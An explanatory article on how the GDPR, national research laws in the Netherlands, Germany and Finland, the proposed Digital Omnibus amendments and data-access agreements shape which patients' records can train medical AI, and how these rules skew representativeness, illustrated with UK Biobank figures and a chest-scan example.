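# How the GDPR and data-access agreements limit medical AI training data, and who is left out

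## What data does medical AI learn from, and when is it representative?

Medical AI is software that uses patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate something about a patient, such as whether a mole is a melanoma or how likely sepsis is in the next few hours. Developers train a model on a large number of records, called the training set, usually with the correct answer attached to each. They adjust the model until its answers are close to correct. How well the model works depends heavily on which patients are in the training set and on what their doctors wrote down.

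Hospitals hold much of the data that medical AI learns from. Their electronic records contain diagnosis codes, laboratory results and prescriptions. They also keep scans, photographs and free-text notes, and the notes often include details that no code covers, such as whether a patient lives alone. General practitioners (GPs) have records on many people who have never stayed in hospital. Registries collect a few standard facts about every case of a disease in a defined area. Chiolero (2026) notes in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* that an exhaustive cancer registry is representative of its area, but registries are expensive and often slow. Genomes often come from biobanks, which store samples and data from volunteers. UK Biobank, with about 500,000 participants, is among the best known, and researchers have documented its gaps in detail.

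The choice of data source changes which patients are included. In *Genetic and Phenotypic Features of Schizophrenia in the UK Biobank*, Legge, Pardiñas and colleagues (2024) found 1,438 participants with a schizophrenia diagnosis. Of these diagnoses, 1,102 were in hospital records, 708 in participants' own reports, and 75 in GP records. Only 462 people appeared in more than one source.

### The legal terms

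Doctors create patient records to treat people, which is the records' primary use. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, a summary of the 2025 regulation of that name, distinguishes this from secondary use, which includes research, innovation and policy-making. Training a model on existing patient records is secondary use.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers both uses if the data are personal, meaning that they relate to someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the controller and is responsible for that use. The hospital or practice is normally the controller of a patient record. A developer who receives identifiable records and decides what to do with them also becomes a controller, while a company that only follows the hospital's instructions is a processor.

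Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of special category data, which includes data on health, genetics, ethnic origin and several other matters, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Member states can add further conditions for health and genetic data. In the United Kingdom, *What are the rules on special category data?*, guidance from the national data protection regulator (the ICO), sets out the same ban, also with ten exceptions.

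Almost every project that shares patient data first removes the names, but the legal effect varies. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the direct identifiers, and the key linking codes to people is protected and stored separately. Anyone who can get the key can reverse this step, so for them the data are still personal. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which no one can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. To meet this standard, the risk of identification must be insignificant in practice but need not be zero.

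Whether a file is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of EU data protection regulators, describe a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, and the institute decides for itself what to do with them. Their status at the institute depends on whether the institute could identify the patients, so the same file may be personal data at the hospital and anonymous at the institute. The hospital keeps its own duties, including the duty to tell patients who will receive their data, because the data were personal for the hospital when it collected them.

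This boundary may still change. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* text, part of a package of amendments to EU digital law, addresses the definition of personal data, and the GDPR amendments were still being negotiated in December 2026.

### Representative of whom?

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, write that representativeness in machine learning usually means a dataset's ability to support an accurate model for a target population. Developers want this, but they can check it only after training a model and testing it on patients from that population. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* similarly criticizes a related definition from epidemiology for giving scientists little help in finding a representative sample. A more workable definition is how closely the dataset matches the target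 population in the respects that matter for the model's task.

The characteristics that a medical dataset needs to represent go beyond age, sex and ethnicity, and choosing them is a medical judgement. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) looked for bias in a Spanish project on AI for age-related disease. Most participants in the project's hearing loss study had cochlear implants from a single manufacturer, so the findings may not hold for people with other implants.

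The target population needs to be explicit, because a dataset can represent one population well and another badly. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system trained on data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States then used it, and critics found that it generalised poorly. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) states that being representative of one population does not establish performance in another, so even a perfect sample of those three systems' patients would not have shown that the model would work elsewhere.

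Adding more records makes a dataset representative less than one might expect. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI data, treats the number of records as only one of four dimensions of representativeness. Chiolero describes a survey of US Facebook users in early 2021 that drew about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated Covid-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A carefully run online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure. More responses reduce random error, which narrows the margin of error even when the estimate is wrong.

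UK Biobank shows the same problem in medical data. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 491,268 participants with census records for the population that UK Biobank had invited. In the census, older people were more likely than younger people to report poor health. Among participants, they were slightly less likely to, presumably because older people in poor health tended not to volunteer. A model trained only on the participants' data would therefore get the direction of the relationship between age and reported health wrong.

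### The selection formula

A short formula connects the target population to the dataset:

share of group g in the dataset = p(g) s(g) / Σ p(h) s(h)

Here p(g) is group g's share of the target population, and s(g) is the chance that a member's record reaches the dataset. The sum runs over all groups h.

UK Biobank provides real values of s. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that the project invited about 9.2 million people and 5.5% took part. Participation was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived, according to *Systemic Inflammation Is Associated With Future Risk of Fatal Infection*, which takes the figures from the same analysis. Suppose half of a target population lived in the most deprived areas and half in the least deprived. People from the most deprived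 areas would then make up 0.5 × 3.1 / (0.5 × 3.1 + 0.5 × 8.3), or 27%, of the dataset, and inviting ten times as many people would not change that share.

A group's chance of joining can also be calculated from its shares of the population and the dataset. Van Alten and colleagues found that 9.3% of the eligible population reported poor health, against 4.4% of participants. Since 5.5% took part overall, the chance of joining was roughly 2.6% for people in poor health and 5.8% for everyone else. Dividing 4.4 by 9.3 gives 0.47. This is the representation ratio that *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) uses, a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of a stated reference population. It equals s(g) divided by the average s, so it depends only on relative chances. A rule that halves every group's s halves the size of the dataset but doesn't change its composition. Strict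 rules therefore make a dataset unrepresentative only when they reduce s proportionally more for some groups than for others.

For patient records, s is the product of four successive chances, each calculated among the group's records that got through the stages before:

- The record exists. People who never reach care leave no trace in it. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* had as its target everyone with Covid-19 severe enough to warrant a hospital bed. The data covered admissions and deaths, but not the total number of people who were that ill.
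- The hospital shares it, which usually takes a contract. Most patients in the Spanish project came from urban areas, because that is where the participating hospitals were, and one of its studies drew on a private hospital.
- The patient's consent, or the absence of an objection, permits the use.
- The record survives de-identification. Under the EDPB's draft a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, which gives the holder a reason to drop patients with unusual combinations of features.

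Small differences at each stage add up. In the following invented example, group B makes up 10% of the target population and group A the rest.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Record exists | 95% | 80% |
| Hospital shares it | 50% | 40% |
| Consent or objection permits use | 90% | 80% |
| Survives de-identification | 95% | 90% |
| Overall chance, s | 41% | 23% |

Group B's chance at each stage is at most a fifth lower than group A's, but its share of the dataset falls from 10% to 5.9%. Data protection law and contracts act mainly on the last three stages. If group B had the same chances as group A in those stages, its share would rise to 8.6%. The remaining gap comes from people who have no record, so changing the rules on sharing would not close it.

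Multiplying the chances at each stage is exact only if each chance is conditional on the earlier stages. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) multiplies selection probabilities on the assumption that they are independent, and anyone who combines a consent rate from one study with a sharing rate from another assumes the same. This assumption can easily be wrong, for instance if the hospitals that share data also have patients who are more willing to consent. In practice, developers rarely know s. Liu and colleagues point out that developers seldom observe what determined who was included, and that data on the target population often cover only a few basic variables in full.

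### Too few cases, atypical cases, missing variables

A dataset can be unrepresentative because it has too few cases from a group, because those cases aren't typical of the group, or because it records too little about each case. Collecting more data of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

Melanoma on dark skin is an example of too few cases. Most models that detect melanoma learned from images of mainly light-skinned patients in the United States, Europe and Australia, and they do worse on darker skin, write Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*. Here more data of the same kind can help. If 2% of images show dark skin, a set of 10,000 contains 200 of them and a set of a million contains 20,000. The share is still 2%, and a model that developers tune for average accuracy may still favour the majority, but it now has something to learn from. (A low share is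 not always very harmful, either: in their experiments Ceccon and colleagues found that under-representation led to less discrimination than the literature usually assumes.)

Analysts can also correct the shares by giving each record a weight of 1/s. When van Alten and colleagues did this for UK Biobank, the proportion in poor health rose from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the true 9.3%, and weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in the associations they checked. But it also reduced precision, leaving the weighted data equivalent to a random sample of about 157,000 people, only 32% of their nominal size. If a group's s is practically zero, neither approach works. Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, warn that the weights then become unstable or infinite, and collecting more data in the same way brings in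 hardly anyone from the group.

Atypical cases are harder to spot because a dataset may still include enough people from the group. Legge and colleagues compared UK Biobank participants who had schizophrenia with patients from clinical samples and found signs of milder illness in the UK Biobank group. Of these participants, 1.6% carried one of the DNA deletions or duplications associated with schizophrenia, against 2.7% in a large sample of patients taking clozapine, a drug for cases that resist other treatment. The clozapine sample is severe by design, and clinics tend to miss mild cases, so neither figure describes everyone with the diagnosis. But a model meant for a psychiatric ward would learn from milder cases in UK Biobank than those it would be used on, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way would mostly add more mild cases.

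In the formula, s(g) is an average over the group, so it does not show that mild cases here are more likely than severe ones to be in the data. If the records include severity, an analyst can split the group in two and treat the shortage of severe cases like any other shortage. If the records do not include severity, the developer needs a different source of patients.

Missing variables are gaps in the information about each patient. Cross and colleagues describe a model that ranks emergency patients for beds partly by their past diagnoses. If a patient's heart failure is recorded only in another hospital's system, the model cannot distinguish them from someone with a healthy heart and underestimates their risk. Poorer patients are more likely to get care from several institutions, so this error affects them more often. Adding more records from the same emergency department would not correct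 it, because those records would have the same gaps.

Developers can fill in some missing diagnoses with likely values from similar patients, if enough of those patients have a diagnosis on file. Linking the two hospitals' records would supply the real diagnosis, but matching them requires an identifier or code common to both, and de-identification removes that kind of detail.

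## When does the GDPR allow patient records to be used to train a model?

Suppose a company developing software that reads chest scans asks a hospital for 200,000 scans with the radiologists' reports. The hospital made these records to treat patients and never asked them about AI. It offers to replace names and patient numbers with codes and to keep the key. Free-text reports can still identify a patient, so this example assumes that the files remain personal data in the company's hands.

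The hospital decides whether to release the records and the company decides what to do with them, so each is a controller. Both need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9, which otherwise bans the use of health data. Much then depends on whether the project counts as scientific research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) contain the most detailed official reading of that term. The board adopted them on 15 April 2026 as a draft for public consultation, so the final wording may differ.

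The company could avoid some of these duties by working as the hospital's processor and following its instructions to train a model for it. But the company could not then use the scans for its own product.

### A legal basis and an exception

Article 6 lists six legal bases, of which the EDPB considers four relevant to research: consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests. A public hospital will usually rely on the public-interest basis, provided that a law gives it a task that includes research. That law can authorise research in a field without describing each project. The hospital cannot rely on legitimate interests for this research, because public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks.

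The company could also use the public-interest basis if the relevant law covers private bodies, but it is more likely to choose legitimate interests. To do so, it must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the patients' interests must not override that interest. Under the EDPB's draft, scientific research often carries significant weight in this balance, whether or not it is commercial. The balance also depends on what patients could reasonably expect, and the board suggests asking organisations that represent them. Safeguards help the company's case only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires. For example, a data protection impact assessment does not count in the company's favour, because the company must carry one out before using health data on this scale.

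Even with a legal basis, a controller may not process health data without an exception from Article 9, and most of the ten exceptions don't help the company use the 200,000 existing scans. The hospital relied on the exception for medical care when it made the scans. The EDPB expects a controller to check whether the original exception also covers the new use, and building a company's product is hard to describe as care for those patients. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but few patients publish their chest scans.

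The two realistic routes to training a model on patient records are explicit consent and Article 9(2)(j), which covers research. Article 9(2)(j) applies only together with an EU or national law that permits the use and sets specific safeguards for patients, so the GDPR alone does not allow research on health data without consent. The exceptions for substantial public interest and public health also need such a law.

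### When is product development research?

If the project is research, the company can argue that Article 9(2)(j) applies, its interests get more weight in the balancing test, and it may keep the data for longer. The EDPB lists six factors for deciding whether a project counts as research. The first column of the table lists these factors, and the other two illustrate how they might apply to the chest-scan company.

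| EDPB factor | Supports the company | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | A research plan with a hypothesis or stated objective | Trial and error with no plan |
| Ethical standards | Approval by an ethics committee | No ethical review |
| Verifiability and transparency | Published methods and results, minus trade secrets | Results that stay inside the company |
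| Autonomy and independence | Qualified researchers who choose the methods and can publish | Sales staff who choose the questions |
| Aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing | Earlier detection of a disease, even if the company profits | A purely commercial aim |
| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways | A method that no one has tried on this disease | A routine update to an existing product |

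A project that meets all six factors is presumably research. If it misses some, the controller has to justify calling it research, and the more factors the project meets, the more likely it is to qualify.

Commercial research can qualify. One of the EDPB's examples is a drug company that runs a clinical trial for a rare disease, with an independent research team, ethical review and publication. Another is an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The start-up may still use the results commercially. The board's counterexample is a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing and does not share the results.

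Most medical AI development falls between the start-up and the retailer. A company that works with the hospital's radiologists, writes a protocol and publishes how well its model finds early lung cancer has a strong case that it is doing research. Two years later, the same company may want another 200,000 scans only to keep the product accurate on newer scanners. That is useful to patients, but it may produce little new knowledge and nothing to publish. The draft does not rule out counting this as research, but it gives the company little to rely on.

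The hospital's preparatory work can also count as research. The EDPB includes selecting, sorting, labelling and pseudonymising data, if this work has a clear research objective of its own. Running a research database for future projects can count too, if the operator limits access by field of research, qualifications or ethical standards. A hospital that prepares its whole scan archive for sale to any buyer would find it harder to argue that this work is research.

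### Purpose, data minimisation and safeguards

Article 5 requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Checking a patient for pneumonia and training a product are different purposes. For research, however, Article 5(1)(b) presumes that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Neither the hospital nor the company then has to carry out the usual compatibility test in Article 6(4), which considers factors such as the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the patient.

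The presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose doesn't remove the need for a legal basis and an exception, which the hospital and the company must each still have. A hospital can often keep its original legal basis, but the EDPB warns that this may not be possible if that basis was consent or a legal obligation. The presumption also covers only research, so if the company later wants to use the same scans to demonstrate its product to customers, it has to carry out the compatibility test.

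Data minimisation means the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no maximum number of patients, so using 200,000 scans can be lawful if the company can explain why it needs them. For example, if one scan in 500 shows a rare finding, 200,000 scans contain about 400 examples, while 20,000 contain only about 40. The principle also applies to each item of information. The EDPB wants researchers to use anonymous data where it is good enough, pseudonymised data otherwise, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary.

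Data minimisation can, if applied carelessly, hide gaps in a dataset that a developer should find. A company that receives only images and reports cannot check whether people from poor districts are missing. But what counts as necessary depends on the purpose. If the research plan includes testing the model's accuracy by age, sex and deprivation, the company needs those details, though it can ask for a deprivation band instead of an address. Requesting ethnic origin is harder to justify because it is itself special category data.

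Article 5 also limits how long a controller may keep data. Researchers can store data after the first project ends for later projects that are reasonably foreseeable. They do not need a complete plan for those projects, but the EDPB would not accept storage for unspecified future research. A purpose such as "future work on detecting lung disease" could be specific enough, but "AI development" probably would not be.

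Article 89 requires appropriate safeguards for any research use of personal data. The EDPB mentions pseudonymisation, ethical oversight, secure processing environments, confidentiality agreements and conditions on further use. Article 89 also lets national law restrict some patient rights, such as access and objection, where those rights would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

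Patients keep other rights directly under the GDPR. The controller must normally tell them about the new use, unless informing each person would take disproportionate effort. Patients can ask for their data to be erased, but the controller may refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research. They can also object to the use, and under the EDPB's draft the controller may reject the objection if the research is necessary for a public-interest task under EU or national law.

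### Explicit consent

If a hospital relies on explicit consent, it must leave out patients who do not answer, whereas a research law that requires no consent allows it to include their scans. The difference is large for 200,000 existing scans, because the hospital would have to ask people it treated years ago for consent, and some of them have moved or died. The GDPR does not apply to dead people's data, but doctors' duty of confidentiality often continues after a patient's death, so the hospital may need another permission for those scans.

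Consent still gives patients more control, and it is available where no research law covers the project. To be valid, it must be free, specific and informed. According to the EDPB, being a patient does not by itself make consent unfree. However, a hospital cannot refuse treatment to someone who declines to share data for unrelated research. Researchers should not rely on consent from people whose illness severely affects their capacity to give it. National law may let relatives or guardians decide for them.

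The draft gives an example of how this can affect a sample. A private institute wants to study how public authorities treat people with a particular neurological disease. No law permits the use of their data, so the institute relies on consent. A patients' organisation advises that most people with the disease can consent but some are too ill to do so, and the institute excludes those patients. The EDPB presents this as a correct application of the rules, and legally it is, but it removes the most severe cases from the study.

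Payment can also stop consent from being freely given. Compensation for lost earnings normally does not, but a payment that is a significant part of someone's regular income may. A payment of €300 could therefore make a poor participant's consent doubtful but not a well-paid participant's. A researcher who wants to recruit more poor patients by paying them has to be careful about the amount.

Hospitals rarely know in advance which models someone will want to train, so specific consent is also difficult. The EDPB accepts two solutions, which researchers can combine:

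- Under broad consent, patients agree to an area of research, such as oncology, before anyone has planned the individual projects. "Scientific research" alone is too vague. The controller has to compensate for the missing detail with safeguards, for example a website listing current projects, an independent oversight body or an expiry date.
- Under dynamic consent, the controller asks again for each new project or stage. This suits studies in which researchers are in regular contact with participants. It is also what the controller needs if a project falls outside the area that patients agreed to or outside what they could reasonably expect.

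The draft illustrates broad consent with a network of university hospitals that closely resembles one in Germany. Patients agree that the hospitals may make their treatment data available for research in a range of medical disciplines. The hospitals collect data for five years and must then ask again at the patient's next visit. An ethics committee reviews each project, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about new ones. The network could supply scans for the company's project if its consent form had included radiology and lung disease and patients could reasonably expect a company to be involved.

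Patients can withdraw consent at any time. Past training remains lawful, but the company must stop using that patient's scans and delete or anonymise them unless it has another legal basis. The EDPB also wants any technical tool for managing consent to avoid over- or under-representing particular groups. This is sensible, but the draft doesn't say how to measure representation, and patients without smartphones can be missing from the data long before anyone checks.

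### The same request in three countries

The law differs between countries because of two provisions. Article 9(2)(j) requires a law that permits the research, and member states have written different ones. Article 9(4) lets them add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, even for uses that would otherwise be lawful. The EDPB lists research laws from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden as examples, but says it has not reviewed or analysed them. A company can therefore propose the same protocol and safeguards to two hospitals a few kilometres apart, on opposite sides of a border, and get different answers.

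The Dutch act that implements the GDPR permits research on health data without explicit consent only if the research serves a public interest, asking for consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and safeguards protect patients' privacy. Doctors' duty of confidentiality, in the Dutch Civil Code, adds further conditions, including that the patient has not objected. For 200,000 old scans, the company and the hospital could argue that contacting every patient would take disproportionate effort, but they would still have to show that a commercial product serves a public interest.

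The Dutch code of conduct for health research adds an unusual exception that lets researchers do without consent where asking for it would produce a selective sample, meaning that the people who agree would differ from the rest in ways that distort the result. To show that this would happen, researchers need a pilot study or evidence from similar projects, because they cannot compare people who agree with people who do not until they have asked some of them. The code cannot override the statutes, and patients keep the right to object. People who object may be a selective group too, although they are usually fewer than those who never answer a letter.

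In Germany the main obstacle is transferring patient records to third parties. Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows research on health data without consent if the research is necessary and the controller's interests considerably outweigh the patient's. Hospitals also have to follow state laws, which vary among the sixteen states. Since 2024 a federal law on the use of health data has let hospitals use their own treatment records for medical research without consent, but it generally forbids them to pass personal data from that research to third parties unless the patient agrees or another law permits it.

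So a German hospital might be able to train a chest-scan model itself but not send the 200,000 scans to the company. The two could agree that the hospital trains the model on its own computers and releases only the result, provided that no one can extract patients' data from it. This protects the records well, but it requires enough computing power and staff, which large university hospitals are more likely to have than small ones.

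Under Finland's 2019 act on the secondary use of health and social data, researchers can get a permit to use records for scientific research without asking each patient, and they work in a secure processing environment. A public hospital can decide on requests for its own records, while a national authority, Findata, handles requests that combine data from several organisations. Companies can also apply if their project is research. For development and innovation work that does not qualify as research, Findata provides only aggregated statistics, which cannot be used to train an image model. Whether a company in Finland can use patient records to train one therefore depends mostly on whether its project counts as research.

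A project covering all three countries could end up with nearly all eligible Finnish patients, Dutch patients except those who objected, and German patients only where they had consented. The patients missing from the dataset would differ by country, even if the hospitals had identical patients. An analyst comparing the model's accuracy between countries could then mistake the effect of consent rules for a difference in disease.

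The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR and has already written a broad definition of research into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, scientific research is any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. For health data, the research exception also requires the research to be in the public interest. NHS records remain subject to a separate common law duty of confidentiality, so the broader definition does not by itself give developers access to them.

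### What would the proposed amendments change?

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. In *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the Irish law firm William Fry describes several of them as designed to reduce barriers to innovation. The three that matter for training on patient records are a definition of scientific research, a provision on legitimate interests for AI, and a new exception for special category data in AI systems.

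Under the Commission's definition, research includes technological development and may also serve a commercial interest. It must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. These conditions match three of the EDPB's six factors but leave out a methodical approach, verifiable results and independence. A company that never published anything could therefore fit the Commission's definition more easily than the EDPB's.

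The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, issued their opinion on the package in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed the proposals on research but recommended a clearer definition of research. In April, the country chairing the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed one. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), refers to the EDPB's guidelines and restores the missing conditions on method, independence and verifiability. That wording predates the Council's final negotiating position, which may differ.

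A common definition of research could help cross-border projects, because a hospital in one country could no longer reject as "not research" what a hospital in another had accepted. But it would not supply the national law that Article 9(2)(j) requires or remove the conditions that countries add under Article 9(4), so the rules in the Netherlands, Germany and Finland would still differ.

#### Legitimate interests and Article 88bis

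The Commission proposed an Article 88c stating that developers could rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI. In April the Council's chair suggested dropping it because data protection authorities had already confirmed that developers could use this basis. Some governments also objected that the article singled out one technology in a law meant to be technology-neutral, and that it favoured one legal basis over the others. The article would have given people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data, which could be difficult to honour once a model has been trained on it.

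The provision was still missing in June. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the move of much of the reform from binding articles into explanatory passages and EDPB guidance. On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a negotiating position, document ST 14756/26, that restored the provision as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this article would allow developers to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent.

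Article 88bis would not lift the Article 9 ban on using health data, because legitimate interests are a legal basis under Article 6, not an exception to Article 9. The EDPB says that under existing law, medical research that relies on legitimate interests also needs an Article 9 exception. The chest-scan company can already argue that it has a legitimate interest, but it may lack an exception, and Article 88bis would not provide one.

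The Council's position contains a narrow new Article 9 exception for AI, covering special category data that end up in a training set incidentally. Developers who find such data must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. The exception could help a company that unintentionally collected patients' web forum posts while gathering text for a general language model. It does not help a company that asks a hospital for 200,000 chest scans, because that company is collecting health data deliberately.

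The Council's position also adds an Article 25a on pseudonymisation, which could matter more to that company. The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, but KIberblick explains that pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. The data would become personal data again if the recipient passed them to someone who can identify those people, and processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. If the hospital removed enough detail, the company might need neither a legal basis nor an exception.

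The hospital would still need both, because it holds the key. Whether the scans could leave the hospital would therefore still depend on national research law and medical confidentiality. Existing case law already suggests that identifiability should be judged from the recipient's position, so Article 25a would mainly make that approach more certain. Even so, a hospital's lawyers may find it easier to approve a transfer under an explicit article than under a disputed reading of a court judgment.

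#### The arguments for and against

Supporters say the changes would reduce costs and uncertainty. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who presented the Council's agreement, said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The law firm Osborne Clarke expected the Commission's original proposals to provide more legal certainty for AI development without fundamentally reversing policy. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the package in February but considered it largely an administrative clean-up that left in place the rules that matter most to European companies. That criticism is largely accurate for hospital data, because the package does not address most of the hard questions, which arise under Article 9 and national law.

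The privacy organisation noyb takes nearly the opposite view. In noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The organisation argues that the article would let companies use decades of chats and social media posts without asking anyone, including people who were never their customers. It also argues that the article's safeguards add no protection, because they refer to duties that already apply. It expects large American companies to benefit most, since few European firms have comparable amounts of data or money.

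noyb reads the article as making AI training automatically lawful. KIberblick reads it differently: the company's interests must still be weighed against people's rights, because that test is part of the legal basis to which the article refers. The wording makes KIberblick's reading more natural. But noyb has a point that naming AI development in the law could make regulators and courts more reluctant to find against a developer. Its argument is strongest for data that companies already hold, such as old messages. Hospital records are different, since the companies do not have them and the ban in Article 9 still applies. Health details that people once typed into a chat are less well protected, because the exception for incidental data could cover them.

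*The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's first draft in March for removing several of the most dangerous changes, but still urged legislators to reject the whole package. The provision on legitimate interests later returned, which suggests that EDRi's caution was reasonable.

The governments were not unanimous either. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, whereas noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The German objections Rudl describes include the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookies, so they are weak evidence of how Germany views training on health data.

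The Council's position is not law. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission. Parliament's committees for civil liberties and for industry and research share responsibility for the proposal, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* sets out. Their joint draft report, published on 25 June 2026, largely keeps the GDPR safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties text had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

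## What do data-access agreements let AI developers do?

The GDPR can allow a hospital to share 200,000 chest scans, but doesn't require it to. A company that has found a legal basis and an Article 9 exception still has no right to the files. From 2029, the European Health Data Space will require many holders of health data to make it available. Until then, the company has to persuade the hospital to share the scans, and the two set out the terms in a data-access agreement.

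If the company works as the hospital's processor, the GDPR requires a contract. If both are controllers, the hospital is still responsible for its decision to release the scans, so it wants limits it can enforce. The GDPR also doesn't specify who owns the finished model or who pays to prepare the files. If the scans count as anonymous once they leave the hospital, the contract may be the main thing that stops the company from selling them or trying to identify the patients. Kennedys' *Training AI on health data*, a law firm's guide for health technology companies, recommends a contractual ban on re-identification alongside technical safeguards, because truly anonymous data are rare.

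A hospital may refuse even a lawful request. Extracting scans takes staff time, a leak would damage the hospital's reputation as well as the company's, and the hospital may want to build a model of its own. The hospital also depends on patients' trust. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports a letter to MPs from James Frith, the UK's health innovation minister. Frith blamed mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that works for the NHS, for a rise of roughly 60,000 in data opt-outs in four months. Those opt-outs also apply to many projects unrelated to Palantir, so one unpopular contract can reduce the data available to those projects too.

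A refusal sets s to zero in the selection formula for every patient whose records exist only at that hospital. A strict agreement is less drastic, but it can still determine which records a developer can combine and what happens to the model afterwards.

### The usual clauses

Most agreements start with an approved purpose for using the data. Kennedys advises the parties to describe the AI use specifically, for example as a diagnostic tool or a commercial product, because a regulator may reject a catch-all permission. If a hospital releases scans for a lung cancer detector, the company is not allowed to train a heart disease model on them, even though the scans also show the heart. This approach works well enough for models with one task but poorly for general models, because developers build them for uses they can't fully specify in advance.

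Researchers can also lose interest in the purpose an agreement allows. For years, OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English GP records, could support only COVID-19 research. The June 2025 notes of its oversight board attribute a fall in publications to fading interest in COVID-19 research (OpenSAFELY, 2025). The records were still useful for studying other diseases, but researchers had to wait for permission to use them that way.

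The agreement also limits who may use the data. A company needs the hospital's approval before doctors at another firm can label the scans or a cloud provider can store them. Bans on onward sharing also keep the data from everyone else, including scientists who want to check a published result. For example, *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction* (2021) used records from two public bodies under agreements that barred sharing them. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis has to apply for the records themselves.

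Many data holders now also require approved researchers to work in a secure processing environment. The researchers log in remotely and run their code on computers that the holder controls, so they can learn from the records without getting a copy. To take away a result, they submit the file, and a person or program checks it for details about individual patients before releasing it.

Developers can't pool scans from two hospitals if each hospital's scans must stay in its own environment. They can instead train a model in each environment in turn, but someone has to approve the model's export from the first before it can move to the second. A ban on linkage stops developers from matching a patient's scan to a later cancer diagnosis in a registry, even if both datasets are on the same computer. The scan stays in the training set, but without the outcome that would show whether the radiologist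 was right.

The rules on trained models matter most to a company with a product to sell. Kennedys recommends that the contract state who owns the model and any later versions, and whether the developer must delete it when the agreement ends or may keep using it. Data holders worry that a model may have memorised some of its training data, and it is disputed whether that makes the model itself personal data. If the company cannot take the model elsewhere, it cannot install it in a hospital or test whether it works for patients outside the training set.

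Deletion clauses usually require the developer to delete the data, even if it may keep the model. Suppose doctors discover three years later that the chest-scan model misses tumours in patients with scarred lungs. If the company has deleted the scans, it must apply for access again to check how many such patients it trained on, or to retrain the model with more weight on them.

Publication terms can promote or restrict the sharing of results. UK Biobank expects researchers to publish their findings and return derived data for others to use, which stops a company from keeping everything to itself. Output checks often block small counts because a table cell with three patients may identify one of them. This is reasonable, but it can also stop a developer from reporting that a model missed three of the four melanomas in a small ethnic group.

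Fees keep out developers who cannot pay them, and an exclusive licence also shuts out competitors who could. If the hospital gave the chest-scan company an exclusive licence, no competitor could train on the same patients' data or use it to check the company's results. Under UK government guidance from 2019, NHS organisations should not make exclusive deals over raw data. A hospital may still let the developer own the model, and might ask in return for free use of the product or a share of the income.

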